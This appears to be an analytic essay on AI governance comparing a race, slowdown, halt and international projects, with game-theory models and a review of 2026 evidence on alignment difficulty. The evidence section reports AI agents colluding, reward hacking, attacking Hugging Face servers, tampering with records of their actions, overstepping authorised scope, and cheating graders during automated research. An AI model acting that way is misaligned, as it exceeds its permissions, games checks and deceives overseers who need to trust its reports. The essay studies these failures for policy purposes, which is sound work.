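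| Chance that the halt breaks down | Harm done by the halt itself | Probability of very hard alignment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 7% |
| 25% | 10 points | 18% |
| 50% | 5 points | 29% |
| 50% | 10 points | 49% |

A government therefore need not be anywhere near certain that alignment is very hard to prefer a halt, but a 10 percent probability is enough only in the first row. The comparison favours the slowdown, because it assumes that a slowdown would work. But if the halt had a 75 percent chance of breaking down and did 10 points of harm, even a government certain that alignment was very hard would do better with the slowdown, by 70 percent to 81 percent. The choice can therefore depend as much on whether states could sustain a halt as on how hard alignment is.

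A government at 10 percent thinks that somebody will probably be able to control superintelligence, so it still cares a great deal who builds it first. For the United States, signing would mean giving up a valuable lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the downsides of their plan. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore this downside, and it shrinks as a government becomes more convinced that alignment is very hard.

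## If alignment is very hard: one international project or a halt

Some people who fear losing control of AI would exempt a single international project from a halt. States would bar every company and individual government from developing the most advanced AI, and the project would continue that work on behalf of all the states.

### The main designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version. A treaty would make the consortium the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully build advanced AI. Members would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would withhold advanced chips from countries that did not comply. Scher and colleagues later chose the same limit on training runs for their draft treaty.

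The consortium's researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to redesign them until they were provably safe. They would build something slightly stronger only after succeeding. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) makes a similar proposal, and explains that the cap on everyone else would let the consortium study how to control AI without getting caught in a race.

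A more popular name is "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory that many countries jointly fund and run. People use the name for different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five concepts and no consistent view of what such a body would do. The Centre for Future Generations' report *CERN for AI* takes up the European Commission president's call to pool resources so that Europe can compete.

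A new European laboratory would join the race instead of ending it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 critique, adds that the laboratory would lag too far behind the leading companies to do much for safety. The critique argues that a pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies would help, but considers this unrealistic, partly because of their leaders' egos.

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, defends a merger that companies and countries would join gradually. They would first build data centres secure enough to keep out the most capable states. Next they would work on safety together and agree on a plan for keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. They would combine their computing power and methods to build superhuman AI only after completing these steps.

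Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on a commercial precedent. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964, and it built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States held 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from some of its allies. The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later, and from 1973 a new agreement capped its share at 40 percent.

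Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this precedent into a tentative draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that supply the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

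| Design | Members | What outsiders may do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational consortium | Open to all states, perhaps led by the United States and China | Train models up to 10²⁴ operations | Prove AI safe at each level before going further |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | A growing coalition of companies and countries | Carry on, though the project should outgrow them | Build superhuman AI securely and share it worldwide |
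| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others, including China, may join later | Train models up to 10²⁷ operations, or beyond with approval | Gain a lead long enough to slow down when necessary, and eventually build superintelligence |

### What a single project would gain

A project with no competitors can take as long as it needs. It also avoids the risk that each additional developer adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with their first superintelligence, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 41 percent. With a single project of the same skill, the chance would be 10 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because companies that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes.

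A merged project could probably also do better than any of the five. Brundage points out that the world's best security engineer and best safety engineer each help only one company now, and it may not be the company with the most dangerous system. In a joint project, they would test everyone's work.

Secrets would cause less trouble in a single project than under an international regulator, because members would have no separate frontier programmes to protect from one another. However, the leading country would have to hand over its methods when it joined. Forethought's design makes this more acceptable to the United States by giving it a majority and leaving China out of the founding group, but Forethought acknowledges that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict.

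A project can also offer something to the countries it restrains. Under Forethought's plan, states that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to some of the project's AI, a share of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A halt on all frontier development would leave less to share. But this advantage depends on the project succeeding. If nobody can align superintelligence, the project can safely share only narrow tools, such as AI for finding medicines, which most halt proposals would allow anyway.

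### What it would not solve

If alignment is very hard, merging the developers into one project barely lowers the risk of catastrophe. With a 95 percent chance of catastrophe at each of the five companies, instead of 10 percent, the combined risk is almost 100 percent, and a single project lowers it only to 95 percent. Better staff and more time would help if those were what the companies lacked, but not if current methods cannot work at all.

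Two of the designs would also bring the danger closer. Brundage expects progress to speed up once members pool their methods and move computing power from safety research to building stronger models. Forethought wants training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to put the project decisively ahead. A tenfold larger run gains about as much as 27 months of algorithmic progress at Carlsmith's rate. Forethought accepts earlier AGI in exchange for the ability to stop and start, and says that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. That trade is sensible if alignment is moderately hard, but someone who expects alignment to take decades would be giving up about two years to gain a few months. Forethought compares its project with an American one, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations, but not with a halt.

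The consortium proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis avoids this because it would not try to build the strongest models quickly, but its own research could be dangerous if it leaked. One way to make AI safer is to get the same performance from a smaller and less opaque model. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that others could apply such techniques to the largest models and get much more capable systems. They would therefore vet the consortium's research before sharing it, even with member countries. They also concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central body, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. More laboratories would mean more places from which the research could leak.

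Keeping everything valuable in one institution would make it a better target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a large project can keep its secrets. The American public did not learn of it until August 1945, but Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the bomb. A joint AI project would have to employ citizens of rival states from the start.

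A member could also seize the project. Forethought's main worry is that the United States, which would host half the data centres, might take control of them once AGI existed. Its proposal would therefore give leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the models' weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. These precautions matter most if superintelligence will obey whoever holds it. If nobody can control it, a seizure is dangerous mainly because the new owner may be less careful.

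Kill switches could also protect against loss of control, because a founder that lost confidence in the project could shut it down. But a country with a hidden AI programme would have another motive to shut the project down. Brundage sees the same danger in voting rules, since a member could vote to slow the project while its own secret one caught up. He suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random.

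### Where a halt becomes better than a project

A single international project and a halt both require the same ban on AI development by everyone outside the project. The choice between them therefore depends on whether careful work without a deadline would solve alignment, and on whether the project would stop if that work failed.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and a continuing halt as zero. If alignment is solvable with patience, the project builds safe superintelligence 95 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe 5 percent of the time. If it is not solvable, the project either recognises this and stops, or goes ahead and causes a catastrophe. The table shows how probable it must be that alignment is solvable with patience before a government should prefer the project to a halt.

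| Chance that the project stops when it should | If safe superintelligence is worth 20 | If safe superintelligence is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 36% |
| 90% | 42% | 10% |
| 99% | 7% | 1% |

A project that could be relied on to stop if it failed to solve alignment would be worth trying even for a pessimist, because failure would do little harm. A project about as likely to continue as to stop would be worth trying only for people who are fairly confident about alignment or who value superintelligence very highly.

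Harder alignment makes both probabilities worse. At levels 4 to 7 of Martin's scale, the project's own experiments would reveal that something was wrong, giving its staff a reason to stop. At level 8, a misaligned system may pass every test. The staff would then see years of good results while governments waited for the benefits, and a rule to stop if the tests failed would never take effect.

The 2023 consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues may proceed only after it has proved a design safe, so stopping is the default. Forethought's draft instead defines a safe model as one that has gone through extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control. Its scaling policy, which sets the conditions for building stronger models, would need a two-thirds vote, but starting a training run is not on the draft's list of major decisions. The United States could therefore presumably approve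 a run alone, as long as the policy allowed it. Someone who thinks alignment is at level 8 should prefer a halt to Forethought's project, but might accept the 2023 consortium if its members would enforce the safety rule.

At level 9, where alignment requires abandoning deep learning, the strict consortium would never get permission to scale up, so it would amount to a halt plus a well-funded research institute. The remaining argument for the consortium is that the institute could look for a different approach, but a government could also fund that search during an ordinary halt. At level 10, a project would have no solution to find.

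### Halting first and building later

A halt and an international project can be pursued one after the other. Miotti helped design the 2023 consortium, whose stated aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", and in September 2026 urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now. These positions are compatible because the consortium always depended on a ban for everyone else. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a ban because no technical solution is in sight, a reason that would no longer apply if one appeared.

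Starting the project and halting later is riskier than halting first. By the time its members decided to stop, the project would have more capable models and better methods, so a thief or a defecting member would have less work left to do. Stopping would also be harder once the project had a budget, a large staff and member governments that had promised their voters results. Halting first keeps capabilities lower and gives states time to build secure facilities before there is anything new to steal. Brundage's first two steps, security and then safety, could take place during a halt, although he does not propose freezing capabilities during them.

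The hardest part of this order is agreeing to restart, because a country that was behind might prefer to keep the halt. States could settle part of this when they sign the halt. Following Intelsat's example, they could agree on interim rules for a future project, including voting rules, and commit to renegotiating them by a fixed date. The comparison is limited, however. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched its own satellite system in 1971, but that system remained small and did Intelsat no harm. States could not ignore a rival superintelligence project in the same way.

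Several kinds of evidence would justify moving from a halt to a project:

- Researchers can explain why an alignment method should keep working on stronger systems.
- They have repeatedly predicted, before building each permitted system, which methods would fail on it and how.
- Hostile experts have tried to break into the planned facilities and to steal or tamper with models, and have failed.
- The body in charge has turned down a step that some of its members wanted.

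A theory that correctly predicts failures is stronger evidence than a record of passing tests, because its predictions could have turned out wrong. It still can't settle whether a sharp left turn lies ahead, because all of those predictions would be about systems below the dangerous level.

If the ban on outside projects weakens, waiting for all of this may become a mistake. Carlsmith suggests that safety standards might have to change if unapproved projects are catching up. He thinks a decision never to build superintelligence would fail because states could not enforce it well enough.

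How far the standard should drop depends on the danger from outsiders. Suppose an official project started today would carry a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, and a hidden one 95 percent. If a hidden project has a 1 percent chance per year of building superintelligence, another year of waiting is worthwhile if research lowers the official project's risk by at least about a third of a percentage point. If the chance is 20 percent per year, research has to lower the risk by almost 9 percentage points. For someone who puts both projects' risk at 95 percent, waiting adds no risk even at 20 percent per year, so any progress justifies continuing the halt.

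## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 says about the difficulty

A government choosing between a race, a slowdown and a halt needs some idea of how likely each level of alignment difficulty is. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, while other agents proved good at correcting misbehaviour in AI models. Optimists and pessimists about alignment can each cite both findings in support of their view.

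### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) must retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and tried to keep them offline and separate from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

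Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon found the hidden answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

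OpenAI's explanation is fairly reassuring. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Developers can work on each of these, for example by removing impossible tasks from training. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that customers get could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents also wrote openly about cheating in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model produces before it acts), which a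 monitor could read. An optimist could place all this at about level 4 of Martin's scale, where better supervision is enough to stop it.

Pessimists can point to other findings in the same documents. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90 percent of the 533 active on the message board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI also found, only when it looked back, that training had increased this kind of cheating in the main model involved because the cheating sometimes earned a reward.

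Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI also had chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same activity, and they advised that the test did not need to stop.

A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when thousands of agents work in parallel, because one agent's discovery can lead the others to join in. If 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, at least one almost certainly will. If each agent's chance falls to 1 in 100,000, there is still about a 10 percent chance that at least one of the 10,000 will.

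Outsiders have checked only part of this. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact what they wrote, though they reported no important unexplained redactions. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The claims that most support the optimists' view, about the causes and the hundredfold reduction, therefore come from OpenAI alone.

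### Incidents at Anthropic and a shelved model

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an error in an outside test environment had connected the models to the internet. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

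Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both alignment problems in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, but had not fixed them. An optimist can say that the incidents revealed no new kind of misalignment, but they make it harder to dismiss July's attack as a quirk of one OpenAI research model.

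In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An optimist would be encouraged that the tests found a problem and the company gave up a launch because of it. A pessimist can answer that the model failed in the same general way as the agents in July, two months after OpenAI had begun to strengthen its alignment training. The pessimist can add that this model failed openly, and that a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would have been released.

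### Automated alignment research

The most encouraging evidence comes from using AI to do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

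Five agents worked on each problem. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring. They then shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each problem was hidden from them entirely. The evaluator rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

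Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half of its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall.

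The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the research. On all ten problems, the best method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for proposals from six experienced human researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. If results like these extend to harder problems, alignment research could speed up along with the rest of AI research.

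The comparison with human researchers gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours to devise a method and could not revise it after seeing its score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

The corrected models also scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, and by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check, because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

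Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these an agent simply resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden method. None of the reported results came from cheating. However, the developer's own models did much of the grading as well as the research. The monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, and another Claude model ran and judged the open-ended tests of behaviour.

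In a second experiment, closer to what developers hope to do, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that produced these scores. It was also barely weaker than the model it corrected, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system could align a much more capable successor.

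Researchers could already measure all ten problems. In an earlier study, Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical for problems with gradable outcomes, and that the main bottleneck was now designing good evaluations. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why the remaining problems could be much harder. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that survive tend to be the ones they miss. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies by them provide less independent evidence than a hundred studies by different people. Both effects are likely to make a safety assessment sound too confident.

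*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar trouble in three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. The models sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and researchers who read the records often got the wrong impression. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to test and improve the evaluation methods. That could ease the bottleneck, but it is much harder if the models doing the work may be scheming.

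### Developers' ratings of their own models

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It cited greater uncertainty after the incidents in security tests. Three weeks later, it kept the "low" rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

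The people who know these models best still think a catastrophe is unlikely, even after a bad summer. They also have some evidence of improvement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model had the best results so far on the company's behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and was much less likely than recent models to overstep the limits it was given. Anthropic had extended its alignment tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, though it says the tests are still limited.

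But a company that sells a model has an interest in rating it as safe, and Anthropic lowered its confidence only after the incidents. Its testing for impossible tasks in September shows that it had learned from July's failures, not that it could predict the next one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument for the rating partly on the claim that, because earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to have severe hidden misalignment, the current ones probably don't either. The report lists as a limitation that dangerous capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case past experience would be misleading.

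The outside check on Anthropic's argument was modest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on Anthropic's own report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

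Even an accurate rating of "low" would not show that alignment is easy, because it applies only to the models Anthropic has now. Someone at level 8 of Martin's scale expects methods to keep working until a system becomes far more capable than people, so they would also expect today's models to carry a low risk.

### What researchers conclude

Few of the people closest to the evidence claim that alignment is solved. Chen and colleagues write that automated correction of well-understood failures could soon become practical. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". It expects to need sustained investment in alignment and control, and to slow capabilities when safeguards fall behind. Both believe, in effect, that steady work with current approaches can succeed.

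Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but does not work at a frontier company, and he leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical fallback in case today's methods fail completely. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face went almost the way an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over entirely. Cotra, writing for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

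Estimates of the overall danger range from Pope and Belrose's 1 percent, through Christiano's even odds of an AI takeover, to Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction. Some of the spread exists because they are estimating different things. Christiano's figure assumes that people build AI as quickly as they can, and he expects a lower risk in practice. It is also the chance that people permanently lose control, which many of them might survive. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds superintelligence, so a person who thought this unlikely in the next ten years could agree with them and still give a low figure for that period.

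A survey could remove this source of confusion by asking everyone the same question. Repeating it after an event such as the July attack would show whether specialists had changed their minds. But no respondent has a track record, because there are no similar past events to judge by. Respondents also chose their field, often because they were worried or hopeful. Averaging their answers hides disagreement. Three experts who answer 1, 50 and 99 percent have the same average as three who all answer 50, but the first group's disagreement gives a government much more reason to pay for research that might settle the matter.

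### Whether the evidence carries over to stronger systems

All the incidents and experiments of 2026 involved systems that people could switch off and study afterwards, whereas the dispute about a halt concerns systems that might prevent this. A rough calculation shows why evidence about systems of the first kind does so little to settle arguments about the second.

The government from the earlier example puts 50 percent on alignment being easy, 35 percent on moderate and 15 percent on very hard. Suppose it thinks an attack like July's had a 20 percent chance of happening by now if alignment is easy and 60 percent otherwise, and that the automated researchers had a 90 percent chance of doing well if alignment is easy and 60 percent otherwise. These numbers are made up, but it matters that they are the same for moderate and very hard alignment. They are the same because someone who expects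 methods to fail only on superintelligent systems makes much the same predictions about today's models as someone who expects them to keep working with effort.

| Belief that alignment is | Easy | Moderate | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| After the attack | 25% | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| After the automated research as well | 33% | 47% | 20% |

The government ends up less confident that alignment is easy, so racing looks worse to it. But it still thinks moderate difficulty is a little over twice as likely as very hard, as it did at the start, so it has learned nothing about whether a slowdown would be enough or a halt is needed. A more optimistic government, starting from 90 percent on easy, 8 percent on moderate and 2 percent on very hard, would still put 82 percent on easy after the same evidence.

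Each new generation of models is a small test of whether alignment methods carry over, so it is too strong to assume that moderately hard and very hard alignment predict the same things. The results so far are mixed. Chen and colleagues' corrections survived a move to models several times larger, but OpenAI, after patching the vast majority of the reward hacks it had seen, found that more capable models produced more complex ones. If corrections kept working through several large increases in capability, it should seem less likely that alignment is very hard. Pessimists would accept some of this reasoning, but would not extend it to the step to a system capable of resisting correction.

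The line between systems that people can and cannot oversee is also less clear than the argument assumes. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They could not read them all, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They could not have done the investigation in the time they had without it. They did not catch the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

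## Whether rival states would hold back

A government that thinks slowing down is wiser still has to guess what its rival will do, because holding back alone may only let the rival win. Many people conclude that neither the United States nor China will ever hold back, often on the grounds that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is.

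### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whether or not the other betrays him. So both betray, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Promising each other silence doesn't help, because each would still do better by breaking the promise.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who trusts his partner to wait for the stag will wait too. If he expects his partner to chase a hare, he should chase one himself. Waiting together and chasing hares separately are both stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by changing his plan alone. The hunters can cooperate without the threat of punishment, but each needs a good reason to believe the other will cooperate.

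An ordinary arms race resembles the prisoner's dilemma, because more weapons help a state whether or not its rival builds them too. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, argues that superintelligence is different because one that nobody controls threatens the country that built it as much as its rival, while a missile mainly harms the enemy.

### Why competitors cut precautions

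*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early formal model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which turns out well with a probability equal to that team's safety level.

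A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 minus "enmity", which runs from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as disaster). If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses

safety level = µ / (enmity × number of teams),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting precautions. With µ at 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

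Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams each learn their own skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak drops more of its precautions. Treaty inspectors have to show each state that the other is complying, but they might do harm if they also revealed how close the race was. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy also makes trust harder to build.

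The model assumes that a team taking every precaution is certain to succeed, so it leaves out cases where alignment is very hard. It also lets teams cut safety a little at a time, whereas a government deciding on a treaty has something closer to a yes-or-no choice.

### How the risk changes the game

Carlsmith uses a simple example to show that a state can do best by holding back if its rival does too. In the example, if the state builds superintelligence and its rival does not, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 percent, and if both go slowly, it is 10 percent.

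Turning these risks into a game also requires a value for each outcome. Suppose a world order led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival 0.2, a shared one 0.6 (halfway between them) and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to be first. The table gives your country's expected payoff in each case. The three moderate risks come from Carlsmith's example, and the other risks, the values and the arithmetic are illustrative additions.

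| | Easy alignment (risks of 2, 3 and 1 percent) | Moderate (50, 60 and 10 percent) | Very hard (95, 95 and 10 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.594 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| You rush, the rival goes slowly | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| You go slowly, the rival rushes | 0.194 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Both rush | 0.587 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| How sure you must be that the rival will go slowly | No certainty is enough | 84% | 4% |

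If alignment is easy, each state does better by rushing whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the gain from cooperating is small. Mutual restraint is worth 0.594 and a mutual race 0.587, and the cost of inspections could easily cancel the difference. An agreement would be hardest to keep in this case, and it would also do the least to prevent loss of control, so the case for it would have to rest on other benefits, such as preventing war.

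With Carlsmith's figures, the game is a stag hunt, in which both sides going slowly and both sides rushing are stable outcomes. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly yields 0.54 and rushing yields 0.50. If the rival rushes, going slowly yields 0.08 and rushing yields 0.29. Because restraint gains so little even when the rival also holds back, a treaty would have to make a country at least 84 percent sure that its rival will go slowly before going slowly is the better choice.

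If alignment is very hard, rushing is worth almost nothing, so holding back is worthwhile if there is even a 4 percent chance that the rival will too. The 10 percent risk in this column assumes that going slowly means halting, or that the extra time produces a solution. If a slowdown still carried a 70 percent risk, as in the earlier worked example, mutual restraint would be worth 0.18, still well above the 0.05 from rushing.

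If alignment is very hard, your country may do better to hold back even when its rival races. The table assumes that only the first system built matters, but Carlsmith notes that a second developer may add a risk of its own, because the two projects might fail for different reasons. If both had to succeed independently for people to survive, a mutual race at 95 percent risk would yield 0.0015, less than the 0.01 from letting the rival race alone. Your country would then do better to hold back whatever the rival did. At Carlsmith's risks of 50 and 60 percent, the same change would lower the value of a mutual race to 0.12, and racing would still be the better response to a racing rival.

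These results also depend on how much a government dislikes its rival. If it values the rival's order at less than about 0.11, and the shared order still falls halfway between its own order and the rival's, rushing is always better, even at a 50 percent risk of extinction. By contrast, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, finds that the fear of losing has no effect on which of the two games a state is in, because the post compares winning with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, not with the rival's victory. In the table above, a low opinion of the rival matters only because it makes the shared order less attractive, so a government could despise its rival and still be in a stag hunt if it thought the shared order would be good enough.

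According to the post, if extinction is as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when the risk of extinction exceeds 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if extinction is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Governments are unlikely to agree on this ratio.

### Prizes and repeated rounds

At RAND, a policy research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treated the risk as a cost that both countries bear if either one accelerates. Against a cautious rival, accelerating pays if

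(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where A is the value of being first, B the value of being second, x the cautious country's chance of still being first, and c the shared cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 12. A government that puts the shared cost at 10 will race, and one that puts it at 15 will hold back if its rival does.

The value of coming second can matter as much as the danger of catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the United States may be more interested in building frontier models, and China in spreading them through its economy. If second place is worth 80 to China instead of 40, the left side falls to 4, and a much smaller fear of catastrophe would be enough to stop China from racing.

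The race can also be modeled as having many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma can then cooperate, because each can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both states benefit more from careful development in the meantime than from racing. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating. The threat also requires states to detect cheating, so inspections are best set up while AGI still seems distant.

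### When the case for racing undermines itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. It argues that if both are true, racing is a mistake.

Two of Katzke and Futerman's reasons are the dangers of preventive war and of a seizure of power at home. The third is that the advantage could be decisive only if capabilities rose too fast for rivals to keep up, which would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument can appeal to readers who think alignment is fairly easy.

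Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that verification can be far from perfect. That is correct for their payoffs, but the threshold depends heavily on the gap in payoff between restraint and racing, and it is 84 percent in the moderate case above.

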